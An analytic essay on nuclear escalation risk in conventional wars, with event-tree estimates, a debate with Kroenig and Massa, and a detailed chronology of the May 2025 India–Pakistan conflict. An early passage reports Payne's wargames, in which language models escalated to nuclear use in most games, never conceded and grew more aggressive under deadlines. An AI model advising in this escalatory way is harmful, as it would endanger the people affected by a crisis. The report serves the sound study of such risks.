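In a simulation, players choose each step, so the analyst does not have to assign probabilities to the steps. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early experiments with language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in an imagined US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. The models in both experiments are now long out of date.

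Payne's own tournament used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The options were described in words, without numbers showing their order.

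At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). At least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent of the games.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games reaching strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

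The last column includes outcomes that the players did not choose, because Payne included a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Only the affected player learned that this was an accident; the opponent saw just the action. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars resulted from this rule, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war in one game. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games, and these accidents are the part of the design most similar to a mistaken strike on a nuclear launcher.

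In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and never won. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Across 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

These results are weak evidence about human leaders. The models had no families or cities to lose and no advisers or voters to answer to. Some prompts pushed them towards action, for example by stating that an opportunity might not come again. The models were also trained on text that probably included Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. No people played the same games, so the models' tendencies cannot be separated from the effects of the rules. Twenty-one games between three models is also a small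 sample. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

Payne suggests two possible reasons why the models' behaviour differs from the human record. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or human restraint may be more fragile than it looks, because every crisis we can study ended without nuclear use. We cannot tell from the games which explanation is right.

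Payne's results are more informative about AI as an adviser. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon gives lower priority to AI in nuclear operations than to AI for planning and intelligence analysis, and that it used AI for both planning and analysis in the Iran war. An officer who asks a language model for options during a conventional war might get answers shaped by the tendencies Payne observed. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests that testers could wrongly judge a model to be cautious if they never test it under time pressure. Developers have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

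### An event tree for a conventional campaign

An event tree starts with one event, here a conventional campaign against a state with entangled forces, and works forwards through the possible consequences. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Chance, if the previous steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign hits a nuclear asset | 0.3 | 30% |
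| The victim reads this as an attack on its deterrent | 0.2 | 6% |
| The victim disperses or readies nuclear weapons | 0.5 | 3% |
| The crisis ends in nuclear use | 0.05 | 0.15% |

The result is a risk of 0.15 per cent per campaign, or about one campaign in 670. It cannot be compared with Barrett and colleagues' figures, which are per year.

Suppose that AI leads the attacker to strike many more targets and also makes the victim more afraid of a disarming attack. If this doubles both the chance of hitting a nuclear asset and the chance that the victim misreads the loss, the risk rises to 0.6 per cent (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05). Now suppose that AI still doubles the chance of hitting a nuclear asset, but also improves the victim's surveillance, so the victim can see that the attacker has left most nuclear sites alone. If this cuts the chance of misreading the loss to half its original value,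 the risk returns to 0.15 per cent (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05). Whether AI makes such a war more dangerous depends on the product of its effects, so it cannot be determined from evidence about one step.

In the earlier example of five strikes on Pakistani launchers, a good classifier cut the chance of hitting a nuclear launcher from 67 to 13 per cent. But if one was lost, Pakistan's suspicion of a deliberate hunt rose to 46 per cent, compared with 14 per cent without the classifier. If that suspicion is used as the probability of the second step, the combined chance falls from about 9 to 6 per cent. The classifier still lowers the combined chance, but by much less than its effect on targeting alone would suggest.

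Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one describes wars in which the previous steps have already happened. Analysts are more likely to estimate each number as an average over all wars, and that can badly understate the risk because the same conditions push several steps in the same direction. Suppose that half of all campaigns are restrained and half are all-out:

| Step | Restrained campaign | All-out campaign | Average |
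|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a nuclear asset | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Victim reads it as an attack on its deterrent | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Victim disperses or readies nuclear weapons | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Crisis ends in nuclear use | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Whole path | 0.001% | 1.26% | 0.63% |

The four averages are the same as in the original tree, yet the overall risk is about four times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the all-out campaigns. AI could strengthen this link between the steps if the same software that speeds up strikes also leaves less time to explain a mistake.

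A tree with four steps in a line also omits feedback between the steps. When the victim disperses its nuclear launchers, more of them appear on roads where the attacker is hunting conventional ones, which raises the chance that the attacker will hit another nuclear launcher. The attacker may also respond to the dispersal by preparing its own nuclear forces.

The tree also leaves out other routes to nuclear use. Suppose the victim accepts in 80 per cent of cases that the strike was an honest mistake, but still readies its weapons as a precaution in one in ten of those cases. If the chance of nuclear use is then the same 0.05, this branch adds 0.12 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05), almost as much as the original tree's path through misreading.

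Small errors also multiply. If every number in the original tree could be half or double its stated value, the result could be anywhere from about 0.009 to 2.4 per cent. The estimate of 0.15 per cent is therefore too uncertain to present to a government as the risk that its next war would lead to nuclear use.

The tree is still useful for ranking. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance of hitting a nuclear asset, leaving a risk of 0.075 per cent, and another would cut the chance of misreading by a quarter, leaving 0.11 per cent. The first is better whatever the last two numbers are, because they multiply both results equally. That ranking holds as long as neither safeguard affects the other steps. Similarly, an analyst can compare two pairs of states by asking which steps differ, without claiming to know the final probability for either.

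### The sceptics' case

Kroenig and Massa would put the last number very close to zero. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma because a government whose nuclear forces came under attack could instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional or cyber weapons, send submarines to sea, move missiles into tunnels or put bombers on alert. They think almost any of these would be better than starting a nuclear war.

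They think a limited nuclear strike makes little more sense. Such a strike frightens an enemy mainly because more may follow, and a state that is losing its nuclear force cannot make that threat convincingly. The strike might provoke a disarming attack on the state's remaining nuclear weapons. They also argue that "use it or lose it" contradicts basic deterrence theory, which they think is well supported by logic and evidence. Nearly all strategists hold that a nuclear attack on a country with a secure second-strike force would be illogical, but according to "use it or lose it", a frightened state might launch one anyway.

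Kroenig and Massa test this reasoning by considering the situation from each government's point of view. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and keeps its warheads under tight central control. If its leaders feared losing their missiles, they could hide them and continue the war with conventional weapons. North Korea's leader might worry that an American bomber overhead was carrying a nuclear weapon, but responding with a nuclear strike would make the destruction of his government far more likely. Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near NATO countries, and nobody suggests that an American president should respond with nuclear weapons.

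Launching before the bomber arrives would also be difficult in practice. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h would arrive six minutes after radar detected it 100 km away. In that time, the state under attack would have to identify it, inform its leaders, decide, send an order and launch. If it could not, it would soon learn from the bomber's weapons whether the attack was nuclear.

The limited historical record supports Kroenig and Massa's view. There is no confirmed case of an attack on or by entangled forces leading to nuclear use. American B-29s, the type that dropped the first atomic bombs, flew conventional raids in the Korean War while Soviet pilots covertly fought them. In 1991, the US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system. Iraq might have used its chemical weapons for fear of losing them, but it did not, though Kroenig and Massa call this an imperfect comparison. India bombed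 Pakistani positions with nuclear-capable Mirage 2000s during the Kargil conflict of 1999 and used the same type of aircraft again in 2002 and 2019.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement may make war safer. Dual-capable launchers give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state whose position is deteriorating may sue for peace. And if commanders believe that hitting dual-use forces could lead to nuclear war, they may leave those forces alone. Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States can keep using dual-capable weapons and targeting those of its opponents with little fear of nuclear escalation. They suggest that it could reduce the danger further by telling opponents to expect such attacks in a major war.

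### Replies to the sceptics

Several of the alternatives Kroenig and Massa list are steps on the path they criticise. Acton also expects dispersal, alerts and threats before any nuclear launch. Kroenig and Massa accept that protective measures, such as alerts or giving commanders authority to launch, could plausibly cause a nuclear accident, and that this may deserve further study. They have a strong argument for a low final probability in the event tree, but not for removing the earlier steps.

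Kroenig and Massa's objection to limited nuclear use applies best to a state that has lost nearly everything. They accept that a country with a survivable force, such as Russia, can credibly threaten a limited nuclear war. Pakistan would probably be in a similar position after losing a few launchers, since it would have enough weapons left to threaten further strikes and might be frightened enough to consider using one. They also concede that a North Korean leader facing invasion might rationally use nuclear weapons, but they treat this as a separate problem. In a real war the two problems are hard to separate, because a government may be losing territory and launchers at the same time and have to judge both together.

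In deterrence theory, a second-strike force deters by making a nuclear attack worse for the attacker than restraint. It deters a government less well once that government believes a nuclear attack on it has already begun, because restraint no longer seems safe. A misread warning can lead a government to believe this when no such attack has begun.

The argument about six minutes applies when a weapon is already on its way, not when a state loses launchers over several days and has time to disperse its forces, make threats and misjudge the enemy's response.

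The historical record is too short to test a small risk. If the true chance of nuclear use were 0.15 per cent per campaign, it would take about 2,000 campaigns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case. Ten campaigns without nuclear use would rule out only a risk above about 26 per cent, at the same level of confidence. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory. Most of the cases they cite involve attacks by dual-capable aircraft, while the greater concern is attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces.

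The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to that situation. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates*, Matt Korda concluded that strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure, combined with third-party disinformation, risked turning the conflict into a nuclear crisis. This is a judgement about what might have happened, and sceptics can fairly reply that both governments stopped before it did.

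The claim that entanglement deters attack is in tension with the rest of the sceptical case. It works only if attackers believe that hitting dual-use forces could lead to nuclear use, and Kroenig and Massa argue that this belief is mostly wrong. They recognise the tension and present deterrence as something that would follow if the theory were true. A mistaken belief could still restrain attackers for a time, but AI may weaken that restraint, because a commander who trusts a classifier to identify the conventional launchers has less reason to hold back. The argument about the number of targets is sounder, but it applies only to an enemy trying to disarm the state. If the enemy is fighting a conventional war, each extra dual-capable launcher is another nuclear asset that it might destroy by mistake.

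Bahney and Péczeli fall between the two camps: they accept Kroenig and Massa's point about the long record of dual-capable weapons, but still worry about attacks on shared command and control. Jamming or a cyberattack can be limited or reversible, kills nobody directly and may stay hidden from other governments, which makes it tempting early in a crisis. They add that American, Russian and Chinese doctrines all call for attacking command and control systems in a conventional war.

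The sceptics' list of alternatives is least reassuring after an attack on command and control. A government that has lost its communications may be unable to order missiles into tunnels, count its remaining launchers or learn that the enemy has spared them. An analyst should therefore draw a separate tree for these attacks, with a higher chance of misreading and a lower chance that the victim discovers its mistake in time.

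## Working through the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

India's strike on Nur Khan air base on 10 May 2025 is among the closest real cases to the attacks on nuclear command and control that worry Bahney and Péczeli. The base lies little more than a mile from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. India hit it on the last night of a four-day conflict fought with missiles, drones and artillery. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil War of 1999. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls it the worst since the war of 1971.

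Much of the chronology below comes from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. Clary calls it a first draft because false claims from both countries still obscure parts of what happened.

### The first strikes

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack and called it a false flag operation. *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that Indian planners narrowed 34 possible targets to nine and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi approved the final plan on 30 April.

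India struck all nine soon after 1 a.m. on 7 May. Seven were in or near Kashmir, and the Indian Army apparently hit those with guided artillery and drones. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were much deeper in Pakistan. The Indian press reported that India used French-made SCALP cruise missiles and glide bombs against them, and debris suggests India also fired BrahMos missiles. India said it had hit only terrorist infrastructure and would stop if Pakistan did not respond. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that so many were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack and was clearing likely targets.

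Even these strikes came near a possible nuclear site. An older Federation of American Scientists survey noted that Pakistan might be building a missile garrison at Bahawalpur. India was aiming at a site there long linked to a militant group, but a Pakistani officer could not have been sure of that while the missiles were in the air.

Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets that morning. Clary finds evidence for up to four, and India has since acknowledged losses without giving a number. The Washington Post identified one wreck as a Mirage 2000, a type that flies both nuclear and conventional missions. If the identification is right, Pakistan may have destroyed part of India's nuclear delivery force in the first hours. Nothing suggests that India saw the loss that way. India knew the aircraft was on a conventional mission, and the missiles and submarines in its nuclear force were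 untouched.

### Radars and drones

On the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones against targets in northern and western India. India named 15 targets, and videos show its air defences firing, but Pakistan denied any such attack. India replied in the morning with Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, Israeli-made drones that can circle in search of a radar and then dive on it. Debris confirms this attack. India said it had disabled an air-defence radar at Lahore. Pakistan admitted that one drone had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. The following night was similar, and India said it had disabled another radar.

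India described its strikes as a reply of the same kind and intensity. Because Pakistan had denied sending any drones, many Pakistanis saw the strikes as new aggression. Even those who believed India's account may have thought hitting Lahore and Karachi was an excessive response to raids on much smaller cities.

Posen's argument about the by-products of a conventional campaign applies here on a small scale. India had probably just lost aircraft, and each radar it destroyed made its next air attack safer. Destroying those radars may also have weakened Pakistan's warning of a nuclear attack.

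### The night of 9–10 May

Shortly after midnight, Indian defences intercepted what was probably a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. Over the next few hours, India struck eleven sites, including seven air bases. It used BrahMos, SCALP and other stand-off missiles, with decoy drones and Harops to confuse and suppress Pakistani air defences. Peri (2025) writes in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* that India fired fewer than 50 weapons, presumably not counting drones and artillery.

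The table lists the targets that matter most for entanglement.

| Target | Nuclear connection | Evidence that India hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Nur Khan air base | Close to the Strategic Plans Division | Strong: commercial images and officials on both sides |
| Sargodha air base | Weapons storage complex 10 km away, and F-16s with a disputed nuclear role | Strong: images of runway damage and repairs |
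| Rafiqui air base | Mirage squadrons that may have a nuclear role | Weak: India claims a hit, Pakistan says it defended the base, and no images show damage |
| Bholari air base | May have housed a Saab 2000 radar aircraft | Strong for a hangar, weak for the aircraft |
| Radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur | May contribute to nuclear warning | Moderate: images released by India, but no independent ones |
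| Kirana Hills, near Sargodha | Alleged nuclear storage | Weak: an Indian general says a stray munition may have landed there |

A Pakistani official said the attack on Nur Khan destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft that was in the air at the time. An Indian officer said it hit an operations command centre. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters in a report carried by BusinessWorld that an attack so close to the capital "left us with no option but to retaliate".

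That night Pakistan fired larger drones and more ballistic missiles than before, and claimed major damage at 15 air bases. India acknowledged limited damage at four places, and Clary found no images that clearly showed more. Pakistan also said it had destroyed part of an S-400 air-defence battery at Adampur, which would have weakened India's warning network, but almost no evidence supports this claim. Indian radar crews also faced the problem of telling conventional missiles from nuclear-capable ones, because some of Pakistan's conventional Fatah missiles have similar ranges to its nuclear-capable missiles.

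### The Kirana Hills rumours

Social media users soon claimed that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. At least one of the videos they shared came from another conflict. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, judged that a supposed Pakistani government memo confirming the leak was probably forged, because it contained many inconsistencies and spelling mistakes. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, India's director general of air operations, denied that India had hit the hills.

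The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said that, based on the information it had, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan", according to PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025). The Express Tribune reported that the agency gave BBC Urdu a similar answer. This is good evidence against a leak, but it does not rule out a strike, because a small munition could hit a hillside without releasing any radiation.

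In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, a former Chief of Defence Staff, said something may have landed in the Kirana Hills after all. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), India had sent a loitering munition to look for radars near Sargodha, and it may have hit the hills by mistake after failing to find one. Kerala Kaumudi's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes the same event as a drone crash. Hindustan Times' *They hunt, wait, then dive* (2026) notes that the wars in Ukraine and West Asia have also involved loitering munitions.

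If Chauhan is right, this was close to accidental escalation. India had authorised a hunt for radars, and the munition came down somewhere India had not meant to hit. It probably did little damage, since such drones carry small warheads. The denial is more troubling, because either Indian officials knew about the munition and concealed it, or they did not know where it had fallen. In the second case, if Pakistan had asked over the hotline whether India was attacking its nuclear stores, Indian officials could have given a wrong answer that they believed was true.

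### Seconds to judge a BrahMos

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to decide whether the BrahMos missile approaching Nur Khan might be carrying a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) report the remark. The Week attributes its quotation to a video posted on X. Sanaullah is a politician and was supporting a Pakistani argument that India had acted recklessly, so the figure needs checking.

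Sanaullah's figure of 30 to 45 seconds is physically plausible. ThePrint's *Trump feared India could arm BrahMos with nuclear warhead to target Pakistan* gives the missile a top speed of about 3,450 km/h, at which it covers 29 to 43 kilometres in that time. It can fly as low as 10 metres at the end of its flight. If a radar antenna stood 30 metres above flat ground, for example, the curve of the Earth would hide a missile flying at 10 metres until it was about 36 kilometres away (4.12 × (√30 + √10) ≈ 36), which leaves 37 seconds. But a BrahMos can also cruise at 15 kilometres, where radars can detect it from much farther away. A 300-kilometre flight takes more than five minutes, and in 2022 Pakistan tracked a misfired BrahMos well before it crashed. Sanaullah's figure therefore fits a low approach or a late detection better than the whole flight.

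Pakistan could have done little toward nuclear retaliation in 45 seconds. If it still stored its warheads apart from its launchers, it had no nuclear weapon ready to fire. The explosion would also soon have shown whether the missile was nuclear. The greater danger is that a government expecting such short warning might, for example, assemble its weapons early in a crisis or let commanders fire them without further orders.

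CISS's *Crisis by confusion* argues that uncertainty over a BrahMos missile's warhead would force Pakistan to assume it was nuclear. Pakistan's conduct in May does not support this. India fired several BrahMos missiles, probably starting on 7 May, and Pakistan replied with conventional weapons. By the time of the Nur Khan strike, Pakistan had probably recovered debris from earlier BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads. A first BrahMos fired during a nuclear alert might worry Pakistani officers more.

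The US government seems to have been at least as worried. According to ThePrint, the Wall Street Journal reported that American intelligence considered BrahMos capable of carrying a nuclear warhead, and that President Donald Trump feared India might fit one if the fighting got out of control. Indian diplomats replied that India has a no-first-use policy and that its use of BrahMos should not have raised such fears.

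### Nuclear signalling and the ceasefire

American officials were alarmed before the heaviest strikes. Treene reported for CNN, in *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks*, that on the morning of 9 May, Washington time, they received intelligence they called alarming but would not describe. At about noon, or 9.30 p.m. in India, Vice President JD Vance called Modi to warn of dramatic escalation. The Nur Khan strike came several hours later, so it cannot have prompted the call. Clary suggests that the United States might have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces, but has no direct evidence of either.

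Pakistan's clearest nuclear signal came the next morning. At 7.30 a.m. Pakistani time, Reuters quoted the military as saying the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that makes nuclear decisions. By 10.30 a.m., the defence minister had said no meeting was scheduled. In between, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently won agreement to seek a ceasefire. The announcement may have been a message to Washington, as Pakistani nuclear moves in some earlier crises seem to have been. Pakistan may also have planned to hold the meeting and dropped it because of the talks. There is no public evidence that Pakistan moved or assembled any warheads.

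Contact over the hotline between the two armies was slow. Pakistan's director general of military operations called at 9.15 a.m. Indian time, but his Indian counterpart did not answer. India says he was in a meeting, but Clary thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what he should say. The first confirmed conversation took place four hours later, at 1.15 p.m., and a second at 3.30 p.m. settled the ceasefire.

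### India's AI tools and the 94 per cent claim

The main public evidence on AI comes from an October 2025 press briefing by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict. He described a system that combines live sensor data with 26 years of records on Pakistani units. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, he said it located targets with more than 94 per cent accuracy and could show where "a gun or missile unit" would be on the border.

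ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* names two of the main systems. The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) sorts intercepted signals, and TRINETRA works with Project SANJAY, the army's battlefield surveillance system. Altogether, 23 applications fed a common picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), small language models helped analyse the data, and AI summarised events from the previous three hours. A weather application helped gunners fire accurately at long range. Sahni said humans remained involved in decisions throughout.

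The Tribune also reports that the army modified its signals application in record time during the operation. The army can't have had long to test the new version.

None of these three accounts explains what the 94 per cent measures. Suppose Pakistan had 100 guns and missile units along part of the border. If the figure is recall, the system found 94 of them but could also have flagged 100 empty positions, so that more than half of its detections were false. If it is precision, 94 of every 100 detections were real, but the system could have missed most of the units. The accounts also don't say how close a location had to be to count as correct, how long it stayed valid, or how the army checked it. Rediff reports that Sahni claimed "over 90 per cent accuracy" for tracking Pakistani sensors, so the two figures may not describe the same task.

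Even if the 94 per cent figure is accurate, it allows many mistakes. If each target has a 94 per cent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of no error in 20 targets is about 29 per cent (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29). At 90 per cent accuracy, it would be about 12 per cent. Most such errors would presumably waste ammunition on empty ground. The figure does not show how often an error would involve a nuclear-capable launcher, because nothing suggests that the system tried to distinguish nuclear units from conventional ones. South Asian Voices also warns that a system trained on old records could select outdated targets despite its live data.

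### Pakistan's AI and Chinese support

Much less is public about Pakistan. Its air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2022, and its army's cyber command reportedly works on AI as well. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* describes a Pakistani exercise in February 2026, nine months after the conflict, that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and used AI-enabled networks. Pakistan's official briefings attributed the outcome of the 7 May air battle to better awareness of the electromagnetic environment. Some outside observers think Pakistan had linked its ground radars, airborne radars and fighters more closely. Data links alone could do that, so it isn't evidence of machine learning.

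Indian officers say that China helped Pakistan. Sahni spoke of "overt and covert support", and Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the army, said that China and Türkiye had backed Pakistan. The overt support is clear, since Pakistan used Chinese fighters, missiles and air defences. Covert support could include satellite images or other intelligence, but neither officer's reported remarks give details that outsiders can check. India has reason to suspect such help, but it also has a motive to stress it, because Chinese help makes the losses of 7 May easier to explain.

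### Applying the earlier tests

The inventory of dual-use forces predicted the pattern of strikes fairly well. It ranked Pakistan's Mirages and their two bases first, and India claims to have attacked one of those bases, Rafiqui, though not the other, Masroor. The inventory placed less emphasis on headquarters and radars, yet the strike on Nur Khan caused the most concern.

India can clearly find and hit fixed targets. It struck air bases across Pakistan in one night, though none of the damage seems to have disabled a base for long, and Sargodha's runway was under repair the next day. The conflict provides little evidence about India's ability to find and hit mobile launchers. Clary records no strike on a nuclear-capable launcher or on the launchers that fired Fatah missiles on 10 May, although Sahni's system was supposed to locate missile units. A disarming attack would have to destroy well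 over 100 mobile launchers, so it would be wrong to treat the conflict as a rehearsal for one.

Telling nuclear from conventional targets depended partly on knowing where they were and what was nearby, and India knew both for Nur Khan. Bharti stressed the base's closeness to Islamabad at a briefing, and a former Indian officer told McClafferty that its position was "in a sense a message". Other former officers insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities, and these accounts can both be true. The radar strikes are harder to judge, because a munition that homes on a radar's signal will do so whether or not the radar also supports nuclear warning.

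Several false reports persisted for hours or days. At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that Indian missiles had fallen on India's own cities of Amritsar and Adampur. Clary found no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan either misread signs of the coming attack or wanted an excuse for its own missiles. Deepfakes showed Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. None of these is known to have changed a military decision.

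How Pakistan's leaders interpreted the Nur Khan strike matters most for the path to nuclear use. Indian media, citing intercepted messages, reported that Pakistan feared further attacks on its command system. That would fit the second step of the event tree, in which the victim interprets a strike as an attack on its deterrent, but the report is only indirect evidence and comes from Pakistan's adversary. Without knowing what American intelligence saw on 9 May, an analyst cannot say whether Pakistan also took the third step and readied nuclear weapons.

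### Control or luck

Optimists can point to many limits that both sides observed. Neither air force is known to have sent crewed aircraft across the border, the navies did not fight, and ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. By India's account, it struck militant sites first and moved to military ones only after Pakistan struck back. There was less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Clary judges that neither side escalated several steps further than it intended. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate and that both sides believed they could control it. Peri goes further and argues that precision weapons and clear objectives have given India more room to use force below the nuclear threshold.

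Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, draws the opposite conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*. She sees almost no space to contain a conflict once it crosses certain thresholds, because the two countries are so close. She credits one safeguard, their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and wrote in May 2025 that it had held. Chauhan's later account makes that less certain, although a stray drone would not be a deliberate breach.

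American mediation is also disputed. India says the two armies arranged the ceasefire themselves. According to The Wire, the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment credits Trump's intervention, but the assessment comes from his own administration. The timing suggests that both accounts are partly right. The armies did agree the terms over their hotline, but Pakistan first called only after Rubio had begun pressing for a ceasefire, and he was carrying messages while India was not answering.

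The optimists better explain how each government chose its targets, but their evidence is weaker on what would have happened in another round. Chauhan says India had cleared Sargodha for more strikes even after Pakistan asked to talk, and that India wanted to strike last, which only one side can do. The ceasefire came when each government could tell its public that it had won, and McClafferty found that both now believe their approach worked. One of her interviewees expects the next crisis to start from where this one stopped.

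The Indian air force may also have learned a dangerous lesson from the first morning. It left Pakistan's air defences alone on 7 May to show restraint, and may have lost aircraft because of it. Next time it will be tempted to attack the radars first. An Indian account quoted in Bhattacharjya's *Op Sindoor* (2026), headlined "Pakistan Was Completely Blind", attributes the outcome partly to better situational awareness. The headline presents this as a conventional success, but a blinded government would struggle to confirm that its nuclear forces were safe.

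### Why AI's part cannot be isolated

India did not need AI to find the targets that caused the most nuclear concern. Nur Khan and Sargodha are large air bases whose locations are public. Indian planners had taken days to choose the 7 May targets, so people had time to study each one. Sahni's tools belonged to the army, while the air force attacked the bases. The Tribune reports that the other services could use the same data, so AI may have contributed to those attacks, but nobody has linked it to a particular strike.

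Comparing the conflict with earlier crises does not help much, because between 2019 and 2025 India also acquired more long-range missiles, loitering munitions and better air-defence networks, and Pakistan acquired new Chinese fighters and missiles. Any of these could explain why the fighting was faster and reached further. India's air defence relied on Akashteer and the Integrated Air Command and Control System, two networks that combine radar data into one picture. Their success against drones shows the value of sharing data, whether or not machine learning contributed much.

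To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to know which targets the software proposed, which ones officers rejected, and what the officers would have attacked without it. Researchers would also need Pakistani records of how leaders interpreted each loss. India has published a single accuracy figure, and Pakistan has published nothing comparable.

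## Working through a China–India crisis

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in Ladakh. India lost 20 soldiers, and China acknowledged four deaths months later, according to EurAsian Times' *Despite 'Bitter Rivalry', India, China Unlikely To Nuke Each Other*. Nobody fired a shot, because a long-standing agreement banned firearms along the disputed border. Although this was the most serious confrontation between the two countries in fifty years, it barely raised the prospect of nuclear escalation, according to Yuan's *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia* (2022). In May 2025, by contrast, Indian missiles landed near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters within four days of the opening strikes.

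### How this pair differs from India and Pakistan

In *Plus Ça Change* (2022), Dalton sees only one clear nuclear deterrence relationship in Southern Asia, between India and Pakistan. China and India have never threatened each other with nuclear weapons, as Dalton, Zhao and Gupta point out in *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?* (2020). Both have pledged not to use them first, though neither fully trusts the other's pledge. The Carnegie Endowment's *At a Crossroads* (2020), one of the few studies of Chinese views on India, reports that some Indian strategists think China's pledge would not apply on territory that China claims. On that reading, China could use nuclear weapons against Indian troops there without breaking its pledge. Chinese experts call this a complete misperception, but by 2020 they had not cleared it up with India.

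The mountains keep most of the entangled forces away from the fighting. Thakur (2021) describes Daulat Beg Oldi, an Indian airfield at about 5,100 metres that lies 9 km from the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. A new road has cut the journey there from Leh, the capital of Ladakh, from two days to six hours, and may have helped to provoke the 2020 clash. Chinese artillery could hit the airfield immediately. But the Chinese missile brigade at Korla, in Xinjiang, which has both nuclear and conventional missions, is about 1,000 km away. A border war would have to spread far to reach such a unit. Pakistan, by contrast, may keep some nuclear-capable launchers near the Indian border.

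The two sides are also very unequal. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook puts China's military spending in 2025 at about $336 billion and India's at $92 billion, and China has more than three times as many warheads. Most of those warheads are meant for the United States. Kristensen and colleagues assign over 400 to intercontinental missiles and only about 100 to regional ones. But The Diplomat's *Nuclear Shadows Over South Asia* (2024) points out that most of China's nuclear-capable missiles can't reach the US mainland and could easily hit Indian cities.

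### The Ladakh crisis

The standoff lasted about ten months before some troops pulled back in February 2021, and talks on further withdrawals then stalled. There is no public evidence that either country armed nuclear missiles or moved them towards the border. Analysts have identified a few events that might have been nuclear signals.

The Stimson Center notes that some observers took India's deployment of its nuclear-powered missile submarine INS Arihant as a hint of nuclear escalation, but it considers nuclear use between India and China unlikely. If the submarine carried only short-range K-15 missiles, it could not have hit any Chinese city from the Bay of Bengal.

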